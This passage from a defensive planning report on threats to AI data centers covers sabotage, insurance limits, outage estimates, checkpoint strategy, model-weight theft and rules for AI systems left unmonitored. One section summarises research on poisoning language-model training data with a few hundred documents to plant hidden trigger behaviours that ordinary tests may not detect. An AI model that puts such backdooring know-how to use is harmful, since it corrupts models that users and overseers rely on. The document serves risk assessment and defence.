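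Spies may fill some of this gap. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, and may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. That claim is also hard to check from outside. Even good spies might not help much, because the researchers themselves may not know how close they are.

Dispersal also makes sabotage harder. A company with copies of its model and several sites can continue after losing a site, much as Yandex moved its services to undamaged data centers. Clancy and Naugle point out that a country can also use foreign models and infrastructure. But a rival may only need to cause a delay, and corrupted software or a tampered model can spread to every site that uses it. Shortages would make the delay longer. Harris and Harris expect China to slow deliveries of components that American data centers need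 if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

The most serious objection seems to be about escalation. A missile strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war worse for the attacker than losing the AI race, so rivals may not believe the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that states would start with milder and more deniable steps. But deniable sabotage is a weak deterrent, because a company that mistakes it for bad luck has no reason to hold back.

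National security professionals interviewed by Harris and Harris described a different sequence, in which China notices that an American lab is close, steals what it needs to copy the work, and then sabotages the lab in a way it can deny. This sabotage is meant to win the race, and it can succeed even if the victim doesn't understand it as a message. Harris and Harris want sites to be secure enough that any successful attack would reveal who was responsible, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. Better protection would make sabotage less likely, but it would also weaken the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

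Clancy and Naugle's 2026 model also treats sabotage as part of a race in which each country tries to expand its own AI resources and may try to degrade its rival's. The two sides need not reach a stable balance. The model is qualitative, and Clancy and Naugle present it as a first step, so it can show how such a contest might develop but not how likely an attack is.

The strikes of 2026 provide little evidence about whether mutual sabotage would keep the peace. They show that states already at war will attack data centers, which is very different from one nuclear power sabotaging another in peacetime. Planners don't need to settle that question, because the possibility that a capable state might try sabotage is a good reason to plan for covert state sabotage at any site that trains leading models.

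### How a design basis threat goes wrong

NPPP (2013), a University of Texas study of nuclear security, found that the NRC and the US Departments of Energy and Defense all rely on some form of design basis threat, and identified shortcomings in the approach. One danger is that the threat description reflects what operators can afford instead of what attackers can do.

The IAEA allows governments to consider the cost of protection and plan for less capable attackers as a result. The NRC denies doing this, and US law forbids the agency to consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate. Critics suspected that the NRC's focus on what private guards can reasonably handle was in effect a cost limit. Whatever the motive, a description of attackers based on the guards' abilities can leave out those who are too strong for them.

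An AI operator can reduce this danger by first describing the full threat, then marking which parts it won't defend against and who has agreed to handle them. If nobody has agreed to stop military drones, the operator's worst case should still include the damage those drones could do.

Threat descriptions can also go out of date. After September 11, 2001, the NRC took more than 19 months to order changes to the design basis threat for existing plants, and over five and a half years to put a revised rule into effect. Data centers may face faster changes. The first strikes on Amazon's sites and the first on Yandex's were only seven months apart, so both could have fallen between two reviews for an operator that reviews its threat description every 18 months. The IAEA recommends agreeing in advance on extra security measures for each raised threat level. Operators can then introduce these measures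 without waiting for a full review.

For new sites, the IAEA suggests that governments consider planning for stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because later upgrades can be expensive. This advice is especially relevant to AI companies, which are building campuses quickly. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of data centers could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the required level.

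Finally, a description that lists every kind of attacker may still omit that they might work together. An earlier draft of the NRC's rule described attackers operating as "one or more teams". Critics pointed out that a company could read this as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC didn't entirely accept the criticism, but it rewrote the passage to require defenses against both one group and several. An AI operator should be equally explicit about whether an insider might help outsiders, and whether a cyberattack might disable alarms during a break-in.

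Planners can also overestimate attackers. The IAEA warns against simply combining the most extreme features of different attackers, because the result has to be realistic. If planners assume a lone protester with a state's budget and an army's weapons, the operator may spend its money defending against an implausible threat and have too little left to guard against its own staff.

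## Estimating the largest physical loss and the longest outage

After deciding which attackers to plan for, a planner can estimate how much damage those attackers could do and how long the site would be out of use. Insurers have long estimated the largest fire losses at factories and warehouses, and their methods work fairly well for AI facilities. The length of the outage is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on how fast suppliers can deliver replacements.

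### Probable and foreseeable losses

Insurers estimate large fire losses in several ways, depending on how many protections they assume will work. Korn lists the most common definitions in *Risk Insider*, a trade magazine guide for property owners. Normal loss expectancy is the loss with every protection working. Probable maximum loss (PML) allows for one impaired sprinkler system, for example because someone left a valve closed. Maximum foreseeable loss (MFL) assumes that the sprinklers fail and the fire department never arrives. Some actuaries instead define PML as a loss that only a stated share of fires would exceed, so a PML means little without its assumptions.

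A hypothetical new campus has one gigawatt (GW) of IT power in four equal buildings. Each building would cost $12 billion to replace, including its servers, and fire walls divide it into four halls worth $3 billion each.

| Protections that work | What burns | Property loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | A tenth of one hall | $0.3 billion |
| All except the sprinklers in one hall | One hall | $3 billion |
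| Only the fire walls and the gaps between buildings | One hall | $3 billion |
| Only the gaps between buildings | One building | $12 billion |
| None, and the fire spreads as it did in Strasbourg | One building and a third of its neighbor | $16 billion |

The PML is $3 billion. The MFL is also $3 billion if the fire walls can outlast a fire that nobody fights, and $12 billion if they can't. An insurer would want good evidence before accepting the lower MFL, since the Strasbourg fire burned for more than nine hours even with firefighters present.

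Both measures describe a single accidental fire. Korn calls the MFL the worst fire "short of a plane landing on the facility", which presumably also excludes a drone carrying explosives. Attackers who set fire to two buildings could destroy $24 billion of property on this campus, twice the larger MFL. An operator that gives a defense ministry its insurer's MFL as the worst case for an attack could therefore greatly understate the possible loss.

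### What a gigawatt costs to replace

Published estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI facility range from $35 billion to $50 billion:

| Estimate | Year | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, a brokerage | 2025 | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | $44 billion |
| Foxconn, a server manufacturer | 2026 | $47 billion |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | 2026 | $50 billion |

Newer chips explain some of the range. Bernstein priced racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn priced the later Vera Rubin generation at $9.1 million a rack, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A gigawatt site holds 3,557 of these racks, so the racks cost about $32 billion and everything else costs $15 billion. Huang's figure, in Asianet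 Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, includes land, power and cooling as well as computing equipment. The invented campus would cost $48 billion to replace, $32 billion for computing equipment and $16 billion for the rest.

The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt measures server power or total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. A planner who applied the $30 billion figure to a gigawatt of servers would underestimate the cost by about a third.

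### Adding the lost income

The total loss is the value of each building times the fraction destroyed, plus the income each building would have earned during its outage:

Loss = (V₁ × F₁ + V₂ × F₂ + …) + (M₁ × T₁ + M₂ × T₂ + …)

V is the cost of replacing a building and its contents, F is the fraction destroyed, M is the building's monthly income, and T is the number of months it is out of use. T can be large even if F is zero, because an undamaged building earns nothing without electricity.

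Income is much less certain than construction cost. Huang said that a one-gigawatt facility could earn about $40 billion a year. The financial newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this matches the price of deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more pay roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. The example assumes $12 billion, which is $250 million a month for each building. For simplicity, it doesn't subtract the electricity costs an idle campus would save. Foxconn puts these at $1.3 billion a year, so subtracting them would lower the lost income by about a tenth.

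Some campuses only train their owner's models and earn no rent. For these, the planner could use the cost of providing the computing as a rough minimum for its value, since the owner presumably thinks it is worth at least that much. Epoch AI estimates the annual cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital. Replacing the IT equipment every three years would raise this to about $13 billion, while keeping it for seven years would lower it to $7 billion.

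### Finding the longest chain of repairs

The outage lasts as long as the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which project managers call the critical path. Adding up the time for every repair would overestimate the outage, because some repairs can happen at the same time. Builders can put up walls while a factory makes the transformers, but technicians can't test the servers until the building has power and cooling.

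The table shows a possible schedule for replacing one destroyed building on the invented campus. All the delivery times are assumptions, and a real operator should replace them with written commitments from its suppliers. Switchgear means the heavy switches and circuit breakers that distribute electricity and cut it off after a fault.

| Step | Can start after | Assumed duration | Complete by the end of |
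|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access to the site | The attack | 1 month | Month 1 |
| Survey the damage and order equipment | Site access | 2 months | Month 3 |
| Rebuild the structure | Survey | 12 months | Month 15 |
| Receive chips | Survey | 9 months | Month 12 |
| Receive switchgear | Survey | 15 months | Month 18 |
| Receive transformers | Survey | 24 months | Month 27 |
| Install power and cooling | Structure, switchgear and transformers | 3 months | Month 30 |
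| Install and test the servers | Power, cooling and chips | 5 months | Month 35 |

The five months for the servers come from Huang's estimate that computing equipment now takes four to five months to start useful work after it arrives. Nvidia says that a preassembled system due in early 2027 could cut this to about a month. If that is correct, the outage would shorten to 31 months.

The transformers determine the length of the outage. The chips are worth far more, but they could take up to 27 months to arrive without delaying the reopening. Faster construction wouldn't shorten the outage. If the operator already had spare transformers, the outage would fall to 26 months, because the switchgear would then be the slowest item. With spare switchgear as well, it would fall to 23 months, and the structure would be the slowest item.

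Real construction times provide a rough check on the 35-month outage. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. The outage falls within that range, even though it involves only a quarter of the campus. However, a company building a new site can order scarce equipment before construction begins, while one recovering from an attack may have to order it after the attack.

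### Losing one building, two buildings or the power

If an attack destroys two buildings, the operator needs twice as many transformers, and the manufacturer may not be able to deliver them all at once. If the second building's transformers arrive a year after the first's, one building returns to service after 35 months and the other after 47.

Suppose an attack destroys the single substation that supplies the whole campus but leaves all four buildings intact. Repairing the substation costs $0.2 billion. The outage lasts 31 months: three for access and the survey, 24 for the transformers, three for installation and one for restarting the undamaged servers.

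| Damage | Property loss | Outage | Lost income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building destroyed | $12 billion | 35 months | $8.8 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Two buildings destroyed | $24 billion | 35 and 47 months | $20.5 billion | $44.5 billion |
| All four buildings without power | $0.2 billion | 31 months | $31 billion | $31.2 billion |

Losing power costs about 50% more than losing a building, although it destroys almost no property. A planner who looked only at the value of what an attacker could burn would miss the larger loss.

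An operator would probably not wait 31 months for new transformers. It might borrow some from a utility, rent generators or find another connection. If it restored half the power after ten months, the total loss would fall from $31.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Under a rule that ignores active safeguards, the planner couldn't include this earlier recovery when calculating the bound. A less strict rule might allow it if the operator had signed the contracts in advance and the attack would not also affect the replacement supply.

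Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions need the most scrutiny.

| Input | Range tested | One building destroyed | All four without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost of the campus | $35–50 billion | $17.5–21.3 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Delivery time for transformers | 12–36 months | $18.5–23.8 billion | $22.2–43.2 billion |
| Annual income of the campus | $10–40 billion | $19.3–41.2 billion | $26–103.5 billion |

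Income affects the estimate most in both cases. The highest figures are hard to believe because they assume today's short-term prices would last about three years. An operator can narrow the range a great deal by using its own contracts. After that, if the campus loses power, the delivery time for transformers affects the estimate most.

Short-term prices still matter if the operator has promised to supply its customers during an outage. It may have to rent replacement computing, and at the rate Huang gives, a full gigawatt would cost $40 billion a year. The operator would then lose far more than the $12 billion its customers pay. A planner should check whether the contracts require replacement computing or only a refund. If customers keep paying, the estimate should include the full rental bill but not lost fees.

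### How much insurance an owner can buy

Insurers used to cover large construction projects for their full replacement value, but AI campuses have become too expensive for that. Sedat Kunt of the insurance broker Marsh says in ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* that Marsh's policies for very large data centers usually have limits between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion. Underwriters base these limits on the probable maximum loss (PML). For a $10 billion project, Kunt would start at $2.5 billion and adjust after detailed modeling. Kunt knew of only three policies in the industry with limits above $5 billion.

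The market has grown during 2026. In January, the property insurer FM (2026) announced cover of up to $5 billion for data centers, which it called the largest in the sector. In July, the insurance broker Aon (2026) raised the limit of its data center program to $5 billion. Either limit is less than half the value of one building on the invented campus and about a tenth of the value of the whole site.

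High coverage limits require many insurers to share the risk. Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers about $250 million for a single data center construction project. At that rate, $10 billion of cover would take 40 companies.

Patricia Kwan, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, told ENR that insurance covers a third, or at most half, of a large campus's value. For a $48 billion campus, that would be $16 billion to $24 billion, several times the largest insurance programs available, so the insured share of a campus this size is probably much smaller.

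Lost income is especially hard to insure. Kunt thinks insurers could provide $8 billion or $9 billion for a single project if they didn't also have to cover income lost to a late opening. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* explains that the effect of downtime on a large cloud company depends on how much computing it uses and how its data centers are connected. Yet Allianz Commercial (2026) finds that business interruption contributes most to the size of data center claims. In the hypothetical power outage, almost all of the $31.2 billion is lost income.

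That outage could also lead to a dispute over whether the policy applies, since the damaged substation might belong to a utility. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, the law firm McGuireWoods' advice to data center owners, predicts that such disputes will depend on how broadly a policy defines the outside property that the insured site depends on. The owner should settle this before an attack, because even a policy with a high limit won't cover the outage if it excludes the substation.

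### Several policies at one address

After an attack, an insurer can owe far more than the limit of any single policy, a risk insurers call accumulation. The developer, the company renting the computing halls and the owner of an on-site power plant may each buy insurance. If the same insurer gives each of them $250 million of cover, it could owe $750 million after one attack.

Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that the combined values at one frontier campus can easily exceed $50 billion. The danger is greatest on a campus that is still growing, where an accident on the building site can damage a working hall next door and lead to claims on both construction and property policies. An attack could do the same. An insurer that covers several neighboring campuses could also face claims from all of them if they lose a shared power supply.

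No data center of this size has suffered a major loss, so nobody knows how the insurance market would react. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion but would then re-examine their prices. Losing one building on the invented campus would cost at least eight times that amount, although insurers would pay only up to their limits.

### War exclusions and the Gulf strikes

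Standard property, cyber and business interruption policies usually exclude war, so an owner who wants protection against missiles has to buy separate cover. Terrorism insurance may not be enough. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* cites people familiar with a Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the Gulf war, who said its owner had insured it against terrorism and sabotage but not war. Many businesses in the Gulf had dropped war insurance in the preceding years to save money.

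The Iranian strikes made war insurance much harder to buy. Aon's Joe Peiser said in April 2026 that a $100 million policy against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war. The same policy then cost $5 million, according to *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). The most coverage a data center developer could buy for a single property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. An S&P analyst quoted by Hindustan Times put the price for Gulf real estate at a similar 6–8% of a property's value per year, compared with well under 1% in peacetime.

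At Peiser's wartime rate of 5%, insuring the whole invented campus would cost $2.4 billion a year, assuming an insurer would sell the cover. At the prewar rate, it would have cost $120 million. Owners who bought before the fighting were better off, since insurers had about $50 billion of war cover in force in the Middle East at the old prices. But Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned in March of cancellations at short notice and wider geographic exclusions. A planner should therefore check the notice period before relying on a war policy in a long conflict.

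The owner's share of the same $20.8 billion loss depends heavily on what caused it. The table uses the largest insurance limits that FM and Aon have announced, and the most coverage that Peiser thought a Gulf developer could buy.

| Why the building was lost | Largest cover | Loss left with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental fire | $5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Terrorism | $1 billion | $19.8 billion |
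| War in the Gulf, at April 2026 limits | $0.1 billion | $20.7 billion |

Covert sabotage may not fit neatly into any of these causes. McGuireWoods warns that some insurers may try to exclude cyberattacks by groups they suspect of working for a state, even without proof. If investigators take a year to identify the attacker, the owner may have to pay for repairs without knowing whether the insurer will cover any of them.

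### Who pays the rest

The sponsor or developer usually bears any loss above the insurance limit. Large cloud companies often do this through a captive, an insurer they own. A captive can help them set money aside and arrange claims, but the loss still falls on the same corporate group unless the captive has bought cover from someone else. Snape compares this to the way oil companies such as ExxonMobil have long insured their own deepwater projects when they couldn't buy enough cover.

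A company that has borrowed heavily to build its campus is in a much weaker position, because it must keep paying interest while the campus earns nothing and may struggle to borrow more for repairs. Its lenders can lose money too, so they tend to want insurance for the full value of a site, while insurers prefer limits based on the largest likely loss. Kwan told Snape that the uninsured gap between the two affects the credit ratings of data center debt.

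### Signs of a bad estimate

For a worst case, the planner should use the longest plausible wait for each item and explain where it comes from. Some estimates use average delivery times instead. But if transformers, switchgear and chips each have an even chance of arriving by their average date, and their delays are independent, there is only a one-in-eight chance that all three arrive on time. After attacks on several sites, the delays would probably not be independent, because every operator would be trying to buy the same equipment. Harris and Harris report waits of several years for many critical components, which suggests that the 36 months in the sensitivity table may not be extreme.

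Another warning sign is a property loss based on book value, the value of equipment in the company's accounts after depreciation. Foxconn puts hardware depreciation at six times the electricity bill, or about $7.8 billion a year for a gigawatt site. After two years, the $32 billion of computing equipment on the invented campus would have a book value of about $16 billion, but replacing it with the same equipment at the original price would still cost $32 billion. Building costs can also rise, and Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* reports that the cost per watt of a traditional air-cooled data center rose by 5.5% in 2025. Newer chips do more computing, so an operator that only wanted to restore its old capacity might need fewer of them. The planner can include that saving, but should show it separately.

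Spare parts can also make an estimate too optimistic. On the invented campus, spare transformers would cut the power outage from 31 months to 22 and avoid about $9 billion in lost income. Adding spare switchgear would cut it to seven months. If the spares are stored next to the equipment they would replace, one fire or strike could destroy both, so the planner should assume the full 31 months. Parts at another site count only if they fit and the operator either owns them or has a firm right to use them.

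## Estimating the worst loss, theft or corruption of models and data

The property estimates for the invented campus leave out the models and datasets in its storage systems. An attacker can destroy, alter or copy these files without damaging a building, and each outcome needs its own worst-case estimate. If an attacker destroys a partly trained model, the company has to repeat the work done since the last surviving copy. Tampering can waste far more work, because engineers may keep training a corrupted model for weeks. The loss from theft depends on what the thief can do with the copy.

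### Choosing a checkpoint interval for ordinary faults

Each save pauses training briefly, so engineers have to weigh the time spent on saves against the work lost in failures. They usually do this with the Young-Daly formula, which dates from 1974:

T = √(2 × δ × M)

T is the time between checkpoints, δ is the length of the pause for each save, and M is the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which wastes another T/(2M). The total waste is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives T = √(2δM).

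*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by the AI cluster software company Lablup, applies the formula to a 504-GPU cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. A save took an estimated 18 seconds, and a run ended abnormally about once every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. In the main phase of training, the engineers saved every 133.5 minutes, which wasted 2.2% of the cluster's time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. The engineers behind Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived the same formula and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

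Larger clusters need more frequent saves because they fail more often. Doubling the number of GPUs halves the average time between failures, according to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs. Lablup cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes on a cluster that size. If a save still took 18 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about four minutes. Restarting the job may then waste more time than repeating lost work, in which case the formula no longer gives the best interval.

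Failure rates also differ between similar clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on one of Meta's research clusters and 2.34 on another. If save times and job sizes were equal, the best interval between saves would be about 1.7 times as long on the more reliable cluster.

### When an attack destroys the checkpoints too

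The Young-Daly formula assumes that failures occur at random and leave the saved copies intact. An attacker who strikes just before a save does only slightly more harm than a random fault. A fire or a malicious administrator could do far more harm by destroying the checkpoints along with the machines. The cluster Lablup studied wrote its checkpoints to one shared storage system. If an attack had destroyed that system and no copy existed elsewhere, the engineers would have lost a training run of several months instead of 133.5 minutes of work.

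A destructive attack can destroy at most the work done in the time between off-site copies plus the time it takes to send one. The sending time counts because an attack can interrupt a transfer and leave only the previous copy. The table shows the most work an attack could destroy on day 60 of a run with 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour.

| Off-site copies | Time to send a copy | Most work lost | Cost of repeating it |
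|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | $375,000 |
| Every day | 1 hour | 25 hours | $6.25 million |
| Every week | 1 hour | 169 hours | $42 million |
| None | – | 60 days | $360 million |

A daily copy prevents nearly all of the loss and can be quick to send. Each checkpoint in Lablup's case was about 1.3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could transfer in about 17 minutes. A checkpoint ten times as large would take nearly three hours, so hourly copies of it would need a faster line.

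The planner should count a copy as safe only if no attacker in the design basis threat can reach both it and the original. A copy in another building in the same cloud region would not have helped the Amazon customers who lost everything they kept in Bahrain. Distance alone isn't enough either, because an insider with one powerful account may be able to delete copies on two continents.

Datasets need a separate estimate. Guo and Tomlinson point out that good training data can be costly to collect, generate and maintain. A company can download public web pages again, although some will have disappeared. It may have to pay a second time for text that experts wrote or labeled, and it can't recreate records of past conversations with users. The company also needs copies of its training software and a record of which data a training run has already used, because a checkpoint alone may not be enough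 to resume the run correctly.

### Going back to the last trusted checkpoint

Backups made after tampering contain the corrupted model, so engineers have to return to the last checkpoint they know predates any tampering and repeat all the work done since. The most work they could lose therefore depends mainly on how long tampering could go unnoticed.

Suppose an attacker tampers with a training run on 100,000 accelerators and the engineers find out 30 days later. They have to repeat 72 million accelerator-hours of work (100,000 × 24 × 30), which costs $180 million at $2.50 an hour. That is half the cost of losing a 60-day run with no off-site copies, even though the attacker destroyed nothing. The company also loses a month, unless it can find more accelerators.

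Saving checkpoints more often makes almost no difference when corruption takes a long time to detect. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), the usual formula for choosing the interval relies on the unstated assumption that engineers detect an error in much less time than the interval itself. If detection takes 30 days, cutting the interval from two hours to 45 minutes mostly produces more corrupted checkpoints.

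The engineers may also not know when the tampering began. If they discover it on day 70 and the latest checkpoint they can show to be clean is from day 20, they have to repeat 50 days of work, at a cost of $300 million. If the company deletes checkpoints after two weeks, it may have to start from the beginning. Keeping one checkpoint a day for 90 days would take about 117 terabytes at the size in Lablup's case, only about 5% of that cluster's storage.

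None of these figures include the harm from using a corrupted model. Suppose 10,000 companies used it to write software before anyone noticed, and each then spent 100 hours checking the code at $100 an hour. The checking alone would cost $100 million. The planner should also add the operator's refunds and any damage the faulty code caused.

### How little poisoned data may be enough

An attacker may be able to corrupt a model without entering the AI facility or its network. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model a hidden behavior. This is called data poisoning. Developers once had some reason to think that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

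In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

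The experiment planted a simple behavior, gibberish output, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Ling-1T has about 77 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so the number needed may not stay constant for leading models. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar planted behavior, but they did not test whether such a behavior would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe and helpful assistant.

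*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a planted behavior survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, which still scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. But poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, hundreds of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter models. The two experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a finished product.

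Planners have a reason not to rely on percentages, because a company that limits text from unverified sources to 0.1% of a very large dataset could still admit thousands of poisoned documents. Ordinary tests may not reveal these documents, so they could plausibly go undetected for a long time.

Poisoned data can also leave a company without any trusted checkpoint. If the poisoned documents were scattered through the dataset from the start, even an early checkpoint may have been trained on some of them. The upper bound on the loss is then the cost of the whole training run. Engineers might later show that the early checkpoints are harmless, but a planner shouldn't count on it.

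Clancy and Naugle list data poisoning as something a state could do to a rival but leave it for a later version of their model, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. This is probably one of the larger gaps in existing estimates, because such an attack could be cheap and hard to trace.

### What makes a checkpoint trustworthy

Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when they save it, then compute it again later and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but not that the model was clean when they saved it. To check that, they need to know which data, software and machines produced it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping records of data from its arrival to its effect on the finished model. An administrator who can alter both the checkpoints and these records could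 hide tampering, so different people should control each.

The Foundation for American Innovation advises treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strict controls on access and changes. It also recommends a separate response plan for checkpoint tampering, since engineers who react as they would to a crash might reload the latest copy.

Even a clean checkpoint is of little use on machines that are still compromised. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious changes to firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, can survive a new operating system or a replacement disk. Engineers should check or replace the affected machines before resuming, and the planner should add that time to the 30 days of repeated work.

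### What a thief gains from a stolen model

A company can restore a model from a backup, but it can't be sure of recovering every stolen copy, even if police seize the thief's computer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that at least one leading model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The cost of training a model is a poor measure of the worst-case loss. RAND quotes training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but after a theft the owner still has the model it paid for. A thief that could have trained a similar model saves at most the training cost, while one that lacked the chips, data or skills gets a model it could not have made at any price. Running a model is much cheaper than training it. For GPT-4, RAND used an estimate of less than half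 a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

A better bound on the owner's loss is based on the time until others can legally get an equally good model. Suppose a model is six months ahead of the best freely available one, and this lead earns its owner an extra $100 million a month. A theft on the first day can cost the owner at most $600 million in lost sales, and a theft after five months at most $100 million. A thief who only uses the model in secret, without selling anything, may cost the owner far less. This bound assumes the thief learns nothing that helps it build later models.

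The harm to everyone else has no such limit. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. If the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, the loss could greatly exceed the owner's revenue. The planner can start with the developer's tests of dangerous abilities, then estimate how many people could use the stolen copy and for how long. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. Similarly, a theft does less extra harm as equally capable models become public.

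Algorithmic insights, meaning the methods that make training work better, are also worth stealing, and RAND has extended its framework to cover them. An engineer can memorize such a method, while the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. A stolen method may also remain useful after a stolen model is out of date. Attackers can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, which Guo and Tomlinson call a distillation attack.

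The size of the model weights gives a defender some time to stop a theft. Copying a 2-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, but more than 18 days if the site limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. After a strike or fire, guards may be gone and doors broken, so the planner should consider theft even when it was not the aim of the original attack. Encrypting the drives and keeping the keys elsewhere would make stolen drives much less useful.

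The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering a training run and a portable copy of the model. Each additional backup therefore reduces the chance of losing everything but gives thieves another target. A few well-protected copies are probably better than many weakly protected ones. The exact number depends on whether loss or theft of the model would harm the company more.

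### RAND's design for a highly secure site

If a model's theft would be extremely harmful, its operator could accept a much less convenient data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that run finished models and aim for SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. Strict barriers would separate the parts of the system, and some connections would use data diodes, which physically limit information to one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most sensitive components follow their specifications.

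The site would have limited outside connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes similar choices. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every feature the site didn't need. Their design has no networking and few people on site, and it runs only intermittently, so users have to tolerate delays.

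These restrictions would make the site unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND believes operators could build such sites with proven technology, but its advice to begin detailed design and prototyping suggests the complete system still needs testing. The proposal covers only finished models, so a thief could still try to steal the weights during training elsewhere.

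Keeping a model at one very secure site reduces the risk of theft, but a missile that destroys the site could end the service. A planner comparing this design with an ordinary data center should therefore estimate the losses from theft and from an outage separately. A second such site would address the outage risk but would be expensive.

An ordinary data center can adopt parts of the approach. According to the security company Irregular, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need either of the two highest security levels. This technology keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the people who operate the machines. It could be especially useful if intruders seize a site while the model is running, though it would not protect the building.

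### AI systems left running without staff or monitoring

An evacuation can leave AI systems running with nobody on site. If the attack also cuts off remote monitoring, nobody may notice that a model is malfunctioning or that an intruder is using it. The operator should decide in advance whether each system will stop, continue a fixed set of services or hand its work to another site.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how its behavior is shaped. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses how Claude should balance helping Anthropic, the companies that build on its models and the end users. These principles guide a model's behavior, but the operator also has to write rules for the machines, because a model may not be able to tell an administrator from an intruder with an administrator's password.

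A reasonable set of rules might look like this:

| AI system | Staff gone, remote monitoring works | Staff and monitoring both gone |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Continue until the equipment needs attention | Save a checkpoint and stop |
| Ordinary user service | Continue, and prepare to move users elsewhere | Move users to a monitored site, or stop |
| Emergency service | Continue, and move the work if equipment starts to fail | Continue a fixed set of tasks for a limited time if no other site can take over |
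| Agents that can act outside the site | Continue only tasks that remote staff can supervise | Stop at the nearest safe point |

Stopping a training run is fairly cheap. At $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Stopping agents takes more care, because interrupting one halfway through moving a company's records could leave the records inconsistent. But letting agents continue unsupervised may be worse. Guo and Tomlinson treat autonomous agents as potential insiders and want a person to give final approval for critical actions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should wait.

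Stopping an emergency service may do more harm than keeping it running. A model that helps dispatch ambulances could continue answering requests while the operator blocks updates, new users and access to other systems. The site should record the model's work so that staff can review it later. The operator also needs to limit how long the model runs this way, since unnoticed mistakes can accumulate.

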